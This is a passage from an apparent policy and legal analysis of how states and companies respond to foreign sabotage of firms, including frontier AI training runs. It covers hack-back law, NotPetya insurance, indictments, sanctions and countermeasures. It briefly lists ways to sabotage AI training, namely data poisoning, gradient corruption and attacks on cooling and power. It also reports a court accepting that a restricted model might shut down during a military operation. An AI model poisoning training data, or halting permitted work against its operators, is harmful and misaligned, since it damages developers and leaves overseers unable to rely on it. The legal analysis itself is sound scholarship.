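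Congress has considered changing the law several times. It has not passed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act of 2017 or a 2025 bill to revive letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships attack a country's enemies. Senator Mike Lee introduced another letters-of-marque bill in July 2026, but it had not become law by August. It would let the president license private hackers to act against "foreign adversaries" as well as criminals, according to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026).

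On August 12, President Trump ordered a program in which vetted companies, under federal control, can hack foreign criminal groups (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Officials must approve each operation in writing, and they can't approve one that is likely to kill people or amount to a use of force under international law. In October the government was still choosing the program's leaders and had not settled how it would pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026).

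The program would not let B's company retaliate against A's intelligence service, because it excludes as targets any group that is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. But it presumes that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and states often work through groups whose status is uncertain. The hackers who flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 worked for private companies that Iran's Revolutionary Guard allegedly sponsored. A participating company might attack such a group as a criminal gang and then learn that it was a state's proxy. Foreign governments could also prosecute the company's staff. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) points out that an American contract gives no immunity from another country's hacking laws.

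### Insurance after NotPetya

The best-known dispute over who pays for a state's cyberattack followed NotPetya, data-destroying malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya infected more than 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company that was apparently not the target, and Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion.

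Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance against "all risks," including the destruction of data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They argued that a Russian attack intended to do harm was plainly hostile. Merck replied that the exclusion referred to armed conflict, and that no reasonable customer would expect it to apply to malware that reached an office in New Jersey through an accounting program.

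A New Jersey trial court agreed with Merck, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute with eight insurers. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on accounting software that damaged a company outside any conflict didn't qualify. The exclusion therefore did not apply even if Russia was responsible. The insurers appealed to the state's highest court but settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the hearing.

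The decision depended on old policy wording that insurers were already replacing. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023. The policies had to exclude war and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would decide which state was responsible.

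Under rules like these, an insurer might still have to cover the secret corruption of one training run, because the country would keep functioning. The company would then have to prove how much it had lost. It could show what it had spent on computing and engineers, but the cost of releasing a model three months late would be harder to establish. If A attacked several developers at once, or a model that B's armed forces relied on, the insurer would have a much better argument for refusing to pay.

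The wording can also give a company a reason to hope its own government doesn't publicly accuse the attacker. Model clauses that the Lloyd's insurers' association published in 2021 gave the most weight to whether the government of the country hosting the affected computers had blamed another state. If B's president publicly blamed A for an attack severe enough to fall under the exclusion, that statement could help the insurer avoid paying B's company.

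Merck's victory would do little to help the owner of a bombed data center, since the old exclusions plainly apply to a missile from a state at war. Companies can buy separate cover for war and political violence, but it has become harder to get in the Gulf. A gigawatt campus full of AI chips also costs tens of billions of dollars, many times Merck's total coverage.

### Claims after the Gulf strikes

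A company whose foreign property is damaged in a war may turn to an investment treaty, which lets investors from one country bring claims against the government of another before an international tribunal. These claims are against the country where the property is, so Amazon would seek money from Bahrain or the UAE for damage that Iran did. Suing Iran would be difficult because national courts normally give foreign states immunity for the acts of their armed forces.

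The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but not with the UAE. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* concludes that the treaty with Bahrain doesn't automatically entitle Amazon to compensation. Bahrain would have to pay if its own forces had seized the data center or destroyed it without military necessity. Otherwise, it only has to treat Amazon as well as it treats local or other foreign investors, so Amazon could claim if Bahrain compensated a damaged Bahraini company but refused to compensate Amazon. In the UAE, Amazon might still have a claim if it owns the sites through a subsidiary in a third country that has an investment treaty with the UAE.

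Investment treaties also typically promise "full protection and security," which Hickey and colleagues describe as a duty to take due care to protect investments. In 1990 a tribunal applied that standard to the destruction of a foreign-owned shrimp farm during a Sri Lankan counterinsurgency operation. It held that the government wasn't automatically liable but should have taken more precautions, and it awarded $460,000 of the roughly $8 million claimed. Amazon would have to show that Bahrain failed to take reasonable steps against drones and cruise missiles, which would be hard because Bahrain was itself under attack. Some treaties also excuse measures a state takes for its essential security. No claim by Amazon over the strikes is publicly known.

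Amazon's customers may have even less recourse. Cloud contracts usually limit what the provider owes for an outage, and many excuse the provider when war or another event beyond its control prevents it from providing the service. Hickey and colleagues warn that if a contract doesn't mention war, the provider may have to show that the disruption was unforeseeable. That would be difficult for a Gulf contract signed after March 2026.

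### When a company and its government want different things

Because the company bears so much of the loss, it may reasonably act against its government's wishes. Sony canceled a film that President Obama wanted it to release. A cloud company could close a threatened site in the Gulf to protect its staff, even if US officials feared that leaving would encourage Iran. Its directors answer to shareholders and are not responsible for deterring attacks on others.

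A company that has lost its best cluster might want its government to retaliate, while officials decide that the risk of war is too great. A company might instead oppose retaliation because it sells chips to the attacker's country or has employees there. State ownership would reduce some of these conflicts but not remove them, since a ministry and a state-owned company can also disagree.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far relations between a government and a leading laboratory can deteriorate. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from defense contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two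 parallel designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request.

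The dispute concerns how the military may use Claude, and there is no public sign that federal agencies would refuse to help Anthropic after a foreign attack. But investigating sabotage requires a company to open its networks to the government and the government to share secrets with the company, and both would be harder while they are suing each other.

### Would closer protection make a company a target?

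The argument for closer state protection is that a frontier developer faces attackers it can't stop alone. An attack on the developer could also disrupt banks, hospitals and government offices that depend on its models, so the developer has too little incentive to pay for all the security the country needs.

The objection to military protection is that it makes a company look like part of the military. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize that their sites are civilian and to separate military from civilian work where they can, although they admit that separation is often impractical when both run on the same machines. The law of war protects a data center unless it contributes to military action, and an attacker may be less willing to believe that a site is civilian if soldiers are guarding it. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back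 Up Latest Claims* (2026) reports that the head of a defense technology company gave the opposite advice, urging commercial firms to coordinate with the military for protection.

Some kinds of government protection are more likely than others to make a company a target. An enemy would hardly notice warnings about hackers or background checks on staff. But an air-defense battery beside a campus is itself a military target, and missiles aimed at it could hit the data center. Iran justified its threats against American technology companies mainly by their alleged work for the US military, not by who was guarding them. A cloud company that already sells computing to the Pentagon would therefore gain little safety by refusing protection, while a developer with no military customers would have more reason to hesitate.

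## Why do governments usually answer attacks on companies with indictments and sanctions?

An American company may not hack a foreign attacker in return, so any response has to come from a government. Most of the responses the United States has announced are criminal charges and sanctions. Both let it accuse another state in public without damaging anything, and neither has led to a serious crisis. But they are slow and seldom reach the people they name. In the three leading cases, prosecutors charged 15 hackers from China, Iran and North Korea between 2014 and 2021, and none is publicly known to have been arrested.

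A government that brings charges may also be responding in secret. Valeriano and Jensen found that states answered about half of known destructive operations with cyber operations of their own.

### How an indictment works

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether the prosecutors' evidence shows probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime. Prosecutors can also begin with a criminal complaint, which a judge approves based on an agent's sworn statement. Both need much less proof than a conviction, but prosecutors still want evidence they could use at trial, which excludes many intercepted conversations. They also have to identify particular people rather than blame a government in general.

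Prosecutors can easily apply existing criminal charges to sabotage. Of the 31 counts against five Chinese military officers in 2014, 14 were for sending code or commands with intent to damage computers, each punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage*. Prosecutors could use the same law against someone who corrupted an AI training run.

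A trial is much harder to get. American courts don't try people who have never appeared before them, and China, Iran and North Korea have no extradition treaties with the United States. The accused risk arrest only if they travel, so prosecutors sometimes keep charges secret. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who probably would have stayed home if the charges had been public. Xu had gone to Belgium to meet an engineer from an American aircraft-engine maker, and later received a 20-year prison sentence from a US court.

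Charges also show the attacking state how investigators caught its hackers. When prosecutors published the complaint over the Sony attack, the FBI gave security companies details of the hackers' accounts so they could look for further attacks, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The hackers presumably stopped using those accounts, but they had to create new ones.

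### What sanctions freeze

The US Treasury can impose sanctions without going to court. Its officials decide that someone meets the conditions of an executive order, a presidential instruction with the force of law, and add the name to a public list. Americans must then freeze any of that person's property they hold, and may not do business with them. The freeze also covers companies at least half owned by listed people. Many foreign banks also turn listed customers away because they fear losing access to dollars.

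Sanctions may hardly affect a military hacker with a government salary and no foreign bank account, but they would quickly affect an AI company that buys foreign chips, rents computing abroad or wants outside investors.

The January 2015 sanctions over the Sony hack used an order that covered only North Korea. In April 2015 President Obama signed Executive Order 13694, which applies to hackers from any country if their attacks seriously threaten American security or the economy. It covers harm to critical infrastructure, major disruption of computers and theft of trade secrets, and lets the Treasury sanction a company that knowingly profits from stolen secrets. Small errors hidden in a training run fit that wording less clearly than malware that erases data, but a president could sign a new order within days.

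The European Union adopted its own cyber sanctions rules in May 2019. They allow asset freezes and travel bans, and every member government has to agree to each listing. The first listings, in July 2020, included Chosun Expo, the North Korean front company that employed one of the accused Sony hackers. The EU cited the Sony attack among its reasons, more than five and a half years after it happened.

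### From attack to charge

| Accused | Alleged acts | Charges made public | Delay | Known arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese officers | Thefts from six organizations, the earliest described in detail in June 2008 | May 19, 2014 | Almost 6 years from that theft | 0 |
| Seven Iranians | Attacks on banks, December 2011 to May 2013 | March 24, 2016 | 4 years 3 months from the first attack, 2 years 10 months from the last | 0 |
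| Park Jin Hyok of North Korea | Wiping of Sony's computers, November 24, 2014 | September 6, 2018 | 3 years 9 months | 0 |
| Two more North Koreans | The same attack | February 17, 2021 | 6 years 3 months | 0 |

In 2014, the United States charged known state hackers for the first time. Prosecutors accused five officers in a Chinese military unit of spying on companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries, and on a steelworkers' union. In 2010, one of them allegedly stole designs for pipes from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear reactors in China. Attorney General Eric Holder accused China of trying to "sabotage American companies," but the case was mainly about theft. China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

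The 2016 indictment over the attacks on American banks also accused one of the seven Iranians of breaking into the controls of a small dam in Rye, New York, in 2013. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the hacker could have operated the dam's gate if workers had not disconnected it for maintenance. James Comey, then FBI director, predicted that "we will change behavior" by naming those responsible.

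In the Sony case, the FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea, but prosecutors took more than three years to charge a North Korean. Some of that time went into finding evidence they could use in court. Diplomacy may also have delayed the announcement slightly. Prosecutors filed the complaint against Park on June 8, 2018, four days before President Trump first met Kim Jong-un, and kept it secret until September. They haven't explained the secrecy, but a government that controls when it announces charges can avoid upsetting a negotiation.

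In the 2021 indictment, prosecutors alleged that the three North Koreans belonged to their country's military intelligence service. Prosecutors had more success with people who laundered money for the hackers. Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American, agreed to plead guilty in a separate case. He and Ramon Abbas, whom prosecutors had already charged in another case, had laundered money from a North Korean theft at a Maltese bank. Investigators also seized about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency stolen from a New York financial company, according to the Justice Department's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021). That was roughly 16 percent of the company's loss.

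### Why governments choose these tools

Governments favor indictments and sanctions mainly because the accused state can be angry about them without having to do much. No equipment breaks and nobody dies. China responded to charges in 2014 with a diplomatic protest and called off a series of meetings. Charges and sanctions also let a government keep any secret access it has to the attacker's networks, as long as the court papers don't reveal it.

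Charges also make an accusation more credible. Many experts doubted the FBI's short statement about Sony in 2014, but the detailed complaint of 2018 left much less room for doubt. *US charges North Korean hacker in Sony, WannaCry cyberattacks* (Bing and Lynch, 2018) described the charges as part of a strategy to deter attacks by naming and shaming. Shame may do little to punish North Korea's government, but allies, insurers and other companies also read the evidence, and some act on it.

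The choice also follows from who responds first. A hacked company calls the FBI, which normally builds criminal cases. Wiping a studio's computers is a crime, so prosecutors can charge it without anyone deciding whether it was an act of war. A military response would need approval from much more senior officials, who would have to explain why one company's loss justified the risk.

Often the attacking state also has no suitable target for retaliation. North Korea had no equivalent of Sony, and American banks would have gained nothing from an attack on Iranian bank websites. In the 2014 case, retaliation in kind would have meant stealing designs from Chinese companies to help American ones, which the United States says it doesn't do.

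### Do they change anything?

The best evidence that indictments and sanctions can reduce attacks on companies comes from China. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had fallen steeply since the middle of 2014, around the time of the first indictments. In the summer of 2015 American officials revealed that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from theft. That September Xi Jinping and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies.

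FireEye did not credit the charges alone, and their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption at the time, which may have stopped officers from hacking companies for extra money. Much of the work also moved from the military to China's Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled, so undetected break-ins may explain some of the apparent fall. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported hacking attempts on American technology and drug companies within days of the 2015 agreement. By late 2018, US officials were openly accusing China of breaking it.

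Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, and Robert Williams argued that year that indicting Chinese hackers had failed, since the theft continued and almost nobody faced trial. Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), thought deterrence was too narrow a test, because charges can also support sanctions and show other states what conduct the United States considers unacceptable. They have a point, but these benefits are hard to measure, and Comey had promised a change in behavior.

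In 2015 China apparently wanted to avoid sanctions on large companies just before a summit, so I don't think the charges alone explain the Chinese case.

 Officers who never leave China can ignore an arrest warrant much more easily than an exporter can ignore the loss of its American customers.

Indictments and sanctions have failed most clearly against North Korea. Park was believed to be there when the charges came out, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), and the country was already under heavy sanctions. The hackers whom prosecutors linked to the Sony hack also stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Ten years later, the FBI blamed North Korea for a theft almost 80 times as large.

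### China names American operatives

China used to deny such accusations, but it now makes similar ones. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents, put them on a wanted list and offered a reward for help catching them. The police accused them of hacking the systems of the Asian Winter Games, which Harbin had hosted that February. Chinese state media also accused the three of attacking critical infrastructure and taking part in operations against Huawei and other companies.

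China published far less evidence than American prosecutors did in the Sony case, so outsiders can't check whether the three did any of this. The accusation still shows that China finds the method useful. A public accusation lets the government tell its public, at almost no risk, that it has responded to American hacking. American intelligence officers also travel more widely than North Korean ones, so being publicly accused may restrict them more.

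### Cyber operations in reply

The United States has sometimes gone further. The Washington Post reported that in 2017 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, flooded the computers of North Korea's military intelligence service with traffic. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Cyber Command reportedly attacked a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Both operations targeted government bodies, and the United States did not announce either as a response to an attack on a company.

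Disruption by court order falls between these operations and an indictment. In August 2026 the FBI seized internet domains belonging to QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state hackers used against American critical infrastructure, according to the Justice Department (2026). Seizures like this take away some of the hackers' tools, at least for a while, and don't require the government to break into a computer in China.

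American policy is shifting toward offensive cyber operations, with new funding for them and the August 2026 program for hacking foreign criminal groups. But the government has not announced a policy of damaging foreign companies in retaliation when their governments damage American ones.

### Stryker and Binance

On March 11, 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, hackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, a medical equipment company based in Michigan. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they did it by abusing Microsoft Intune, a tool companies use to manage their computers and phones remotely. The attack stopped manufacturing, ordering and shipping for a time and affected some hospital orders in Britain. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the attack reduced Stryker's first-quarter earnings, but that the company fully restored its systems and kept its forecast for the year.

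A group called Handala claimed the attack and described it as retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies. Eight days later the United States seized four of the group's internet domains and said Iran's intelligence ministry was behind the group. The Justice Department (2026) also pointed to a standing reward of up to $10 million for information on foreign state hackers, but charged nobody. This response was much faster than the one to the Sony attack, partly because a seizure doesn't require investigators to identify individual hackers.

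The U.S. seizure of Handala's domains achieved little, because the group's website was back within a day (Vicens, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains*). Invented groups like Handala are also easy to replace, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Iran can drop one if the United States indicts or sanctions it. Even killing a commander may not stop the attacks. According to the security company Dataminr, an unconfirmed report says that the head of the unit behind Handala died in Israeli strikes shortly before the attack on Stryker.

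In November Handala claimed to have sent bomb threats to American prisons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*. Officials in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma confirmed that hackers had displayed such threats on inmates' tablets, according to Arab News' *Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails* (2026).

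The United States did charge other Iranian hackers that summer. On August 18 prosecutors charged 17 people over break-ins at universities, companies and government agencies, according to ABC News' *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say* (2026). Six days later the Treasury sanctioned five people, including four of the 17, according to *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Treasury also announced that some of the hackers had attacked Iranian companies for their own profit. That announcement may cause them more trouble in Tehran than losing access to American banks, where they probably have no accounts. *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (Starks, 2026) notes doubts about whether the sanctions will change anyone's behavior.

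After the Binance theft, a fast response mattered more than punishment. Hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on or about October 29, 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea two days later (The Korea Times, *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft*, 2026). The FBI published the addresses where the hackers kept the money and urged other companies to block transactions from those addresses (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). By then the hackers had already made thousands of transactions to hide where the money came from. A fast response can at least freeze stolen money before it reaches someone else, but it can't recover three months of lost AI training.

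### Would the habit survive an attack on a frontier AI project?

If state A secretly spoiled one training run in the United States, the first public response would probably still be charges or sanctions, because existing law covers the crime, nobody would have died, and investigators would need weeks or months to be sure who did it. Even while American aircraft were bombing Iran, the announced response to the attack on Stryker was a court order against four websites. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the war gave the United States plenty of other ways to hurt Iran.

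Charges do not help a developer that has fallen behind. If prosecutors took as long as they did in the Sony case, they would name a suspect nearly four years after the attack, long after the sabotaged model had become obsolete. They would also have to describe the damage, and A would then learn how well its sabotage had worked. The developer might prefer to keep the damage secret from its investors and competitors.

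Sanctions could do more if they targeted A's leading AI company instead of the hackers. Cutting the company off from foreign chips, cloud computing and investors might delay its next model without any sabotage. But if the company had no part in the attack, the United States would be punishing it for what its government did, and A could do the same to American companies. Sanctions would also do little to a company that already had few dealings with the United States.

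A government that thought the months lost to sabotage might decide which country led in AI would therefore be tempted to add a covert operation to the criminal charges. The public might see only the indictment and conclude that the government had responded in the usual way. The government would find it much harder to keep responding publicly with only indictments after a third or fourth sabotaged training run, or after a physical attack that killed data center staff, because voters and legislators would ask why it had not done more.

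## When does international law allow a state to answer sabotage in kind?

International law gives a sabotaged state no general right to respond in kind. If state A breaks an obligation to state B, B may break one it owes to A, but only to make A stop and repair the harm, and never by using force. Corrupting an AI training run may not be a breach, because governments disagree about whether secretly tampering with computers in another country is unlawful in itself. If B responds by shutting down a private data center in A, it will have a defensible legal case only in fairly narrow circumstances.

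### Three lawful replies

The least risky reply is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. B can cut back diplomatic contacts, end aid or refuse to sell A chips, and it doesn't have to show that A broke the law. Most sanctions that governments impose over attacks on companies are retorsion. An embargo may not be retorsion if B has promised in a treaty to allow the trade with A. World Trade Organization members normally need its permission to suspend trade commitments in a dispute under its rules, though they can sometimes rely on a national security exception.

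A countermeasure is an act short of force that would be unlawful if the other state had not acted unlawfully first. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, gives the example of the ransomware attacks that crippled Costa Rica's customs, payroll and health systems in 2022. If a state was responsible, Costa Rica could have disabled the servers behind the attacks, or responded outside cyberspace by freezing that state's assets or withholding money owed to it.

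Self-defense is the only one of the three that allows military force. B may use it against an armed attack, which is much more violent than most sabotage.

Governments rarely say which kind of reply they are making, so lawyers have few clear examples. Dias cites one exception, the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which expressly allows countermeasures against unlawful economic pressure.

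### The conditions for a countermeasure

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its Articles on State Responsibility. Courts and most governments treat the Articles as the main guide to customary law, even though they are not a treaty. Customary law comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it.

| Article | Rule |
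|---|---|
| 22 | A valid countermeasure is lawful, although the same act would otherwise be a breach |
| 49 | B may act only against the state responsible for a breach, only to make it comply, only for a time, and as far as possible in a way that lets B resume its own obligations |
| 50 | B may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or violate the protection of diplomats |
| 51 | The measure must be commensurate with the injury |
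| 52 | B must first demand that A comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, with an exception to the notice requirement for urgent measures |
| 53 | B must stop once A has complied |
| 54 | The Articles leave open what states other than the victim may do |

In the *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1928, between Portugal and Germany, the arbitrators found that Germany's reprisal had failed several conditions at once. In October 1914, while Portugal was neutral in the First World War, Portuguese soldiers at a border post in Angola killed three Germans after a misunderstanding. German colonial troops then attacked Portuguese posts. The arbitrators held that the killings had not breached international law, that Germany had not first asked Portugal for redress, and that its attacks were out of all proportion to the incident. International law still allowed states to use some force in reprisal in 1914,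 but the UN Charter has since prohibited it.

Later cases made the test of proportionality less mechanical. In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure cost Air France more than France's refusal had cost Pan Am. The arbitrators in the *Air Services* case still accepted it, because they also weighed the principle at stake for American aviation policy. According to *Article 51. Proportionality*, an official United Nations commentary, they admitted that their assessment was very approximate, and one of them seriously doubted the result.

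The International Court of Justice was stricter in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997. Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, agreed in a 1977 treaty, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own side. The court found that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river and had continuing effects on the area's ecology. The court also said that a countermeasure must be meant to induce compliance and must "therefore be reversible," but it did not have to decide whether the diversion met that condition.

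Governments still dispute parts of this list. While the commission was drafting the Articles, the United States argued that customary law did not clearly support any conditions beyond necessity and proportionality. Dias writes that Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to countermeasures in cyberspace altogether, on legal or political grounds. China objected in 2017, but its government has since freely called its own trade measures "countermeasures". The two states most likely to be in the positions of A and B have therefore both resisted some part of these rules. But their lawyers at least use the same terms. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a report by European and Chinese experts for a Geneva research center, covers much the same conditions.

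Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply this law to hacking. Scholars and practitioners wrote its 154 rules for CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia. The manual is not legally binding, but government lawyers often start from it, even when they disagree with it.

### Is it unlawful to corrupt a training run?

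B can't take a countermeasure unless A broke an obligation to B. The most promising candidate is A's duty to respect B's sovereignty, meaning B's authority over its own territory. That authority covers privately owned computers as well as the government's.

Britain treats sovereignty in cyberspace as a principle behind other rules, not as a rule that a state can break. In its view, cyber sabotage is unlawful only if it breaches a more specific rule, such as the ban on intervention. France's defense ministry, by contrast, declared in 2019 that a state violates French sovereignty if it launches a cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means.

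Most governments that have published a view are closer to France. By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had a position on record, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a study for CCDCOE. Seventeen had issued a national statement, and ten had only joined an EU declaration of November 2024. Most of the 27 treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can violate, while the United States gives the British view some support. Outside NATO, Thailand declared in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full to what states do in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. The African Union's common position of 2024 goes further than most and rejects any minimum level of harm for a violation.

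Even governments that accept the rule disagree about how much damage breaches it. Most NATO members would probably find a breach if an operation caused physical damage or injury, and none if its effects were negligible. They would judge anything in between case by case, including a corrupted training run. The chips still work and nobody is hurt, but the company has lost three months and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

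Schmitt and the other Tallinn experts were divided over cases like this. They agreed that physical damage on another state's territory violates its sovereignty, and most would treat a computer that needs new parts as damaged. They did not agree about operations that leave the equipment working. Whether A has violated B's sovereignty could therefore depend on the method A chooses. Hendrycks and colleagues list several options for covert sabotage, including poisoning data, corrupting gradients (the values used to adjust a model during training), and attacking cooling and power. B would have a much clearer case if A overheated the chips until they failed than if A spoiled the calculations.

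The ban on intervention is harder for B to use. It forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. AI policy is probably such a matter. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asserts every country's right to choose its own path in developing AI. B would struggle to show coercion, because its government can hardly give in to pressure it doesn't know about. If A had publicly warned B to halt its project or face sabotage, as states would do under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, A's purpose would be plain and B's claim much stronger.

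Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, examined almost exactly this question, with China as the target, in an article for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They conclude that the United States could probably poison the data behind Chinese AI without using force, and that a carefully designed operation might not count as intervention either. They know of no rule against cyber sabotage as such. But they don't consider sovereignty as a separate rule, and under the French view of sovereignty the operation they describe would very likely be unlawful.

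A state that relies on their argument to sabotage its rivals' AI projects would have to accept that its rivals may do the same. If A broke no rule by secretly corrupting B's training run, B would break no rule by doing the same to A. B would not need the law of countermeasures, so none of the conditions in the table would apply.

A might also argue in its defense that B's project was so dangerous that A had to act first. Corn and Jensen reject the equivalent argument against China. They think developing AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, and in most cases they don't think it is unlawful intervention either.

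### How sure must B be that A did it?

State A is responsible for what its officials do and for what hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It isn't responsible for a criminal gang's acts merely because the gang lives there, but it might be at fault for knowingly letting the gang use its territory. Most NATO members think states have a binding duty to prevent that, while Britain and the United States think this duty is not yet law in cyberspace.

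No treaty fixes how much proof B needs. One proposed standard, included in CCDCOE's online guide for lawyers, is that the facts must be substantially more likely than not. B has no legal duty to publish its evidence, so it could rely on the intercepted conversation without revealing it. But according to the International Law Commission, B bears the risk of a mistake. If A turns out to be innocent, B's reply was itself a breach, even if B honestly believed A was guilty. Good faith might at most reduce B's responsibility.

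That risk is serious in cyberspace, where hackers can disguise their work as someone else's. Finland has pointed out that a state may be able to identify the attacker only after the attack, while countermeasures are most useful during it. Dias has some sympathy with this concern but sees no exception to the rule that B must know who attacked it before it responds.

If the United States had retaliated within a month of the Sony attack, it would have targeted the right culprit, but most outside experts could not have known that.

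### Shutting down a private data center

Suppose B's lawyers decide that A violated B's sovereignty, and B is confident of its evidence. B's hackers are able to take a private data center in A offline. The company that owns it trains A's best model there and had nothing to do with the sabotage.

B must first have a lawful purpose for striking back. Punishment is plainly not one, and neither is restoring the balance between the two AI projects. A owes B reparation, which means undoing the harm to B or paying for it, and delaying A's model by three months does neither. B can justify the shutdown only if its actual purpose is to pressure A to stop the sabotage or pay for the harm.

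For that reason B can't keep the operation entirely secret. A's leaders won't pay compensation to end a fault they blame on their own engineers. B can hide how it got in and make its demand through a private diplomatic message, but A has to know what B wants. Quietly corrupting A's training run is therefore almost impossible to justify as a countermeasure.

Governments disagree about how much warning B must give. The International Law Commission allows urgent measures without advance notice, because A could otherwise move its assets out of reach, but B must still ask A to comply first. The United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica would drop that demand in urgent cases. Dias thinks these states have not yet changed the law, and that the demand is little burden anyway, since a general public condemnation may be enough and B could act immediately afterward. B's case for urgency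 is strong if A's code is still spreading through its cluster, but weak if its engineers removed the code last month.

Private ownership of the target is a harder problem. B may direct a countermeasure only at the responsible state, but others may suffer side effects. If B suspends a trade agreement and a company in A goes bankrupt, the company has no complaint against B under the law of countermeasures. B could argue that a shutdown is similar, because hacking into A's territory breaches a duty to A, not to the company. The objection is that B chose the company as its target and is using the company's loss as its only means of pressure on A.

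I think the objection is the stronger argument when the company is innocent, though no court has decided a case like this. An investment tribunal ruled on a related question in 2007. Mexico had imposed a tax that hurt American-owned sweetener producers and defended it as a way to make the United States comply with a trade agreement. According to the United Nations, the tribunal rejected the defense because Mexico could have pressured the United States without impairing the protection it had promised investors. The ruling depended on a treaty that protected the companies, and the owner of a data center in A would probably have no such treaty protection against B.

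B's legal case is stronger if the data center belongs to A's government or if A used it for the sabotage. Dias accepts that a state may act directly against the computers behind an unlawful operation, even private ones, to stop it. Targeting the servers of A's intelligence service would be legally safer for B than targeting an AI company's cluster.

Proportionality limits how long B can keep the site offline and what else B's response may affect. Three months offline might be proportionate to a three-month delay if the data center is used only to train models. It would not be if hospitals and banks depended on the same building, since B must consider their interests and may not endanger lives. Under *Air Services*, B could weigh the importance of the principle at stake as well as the financial loss.

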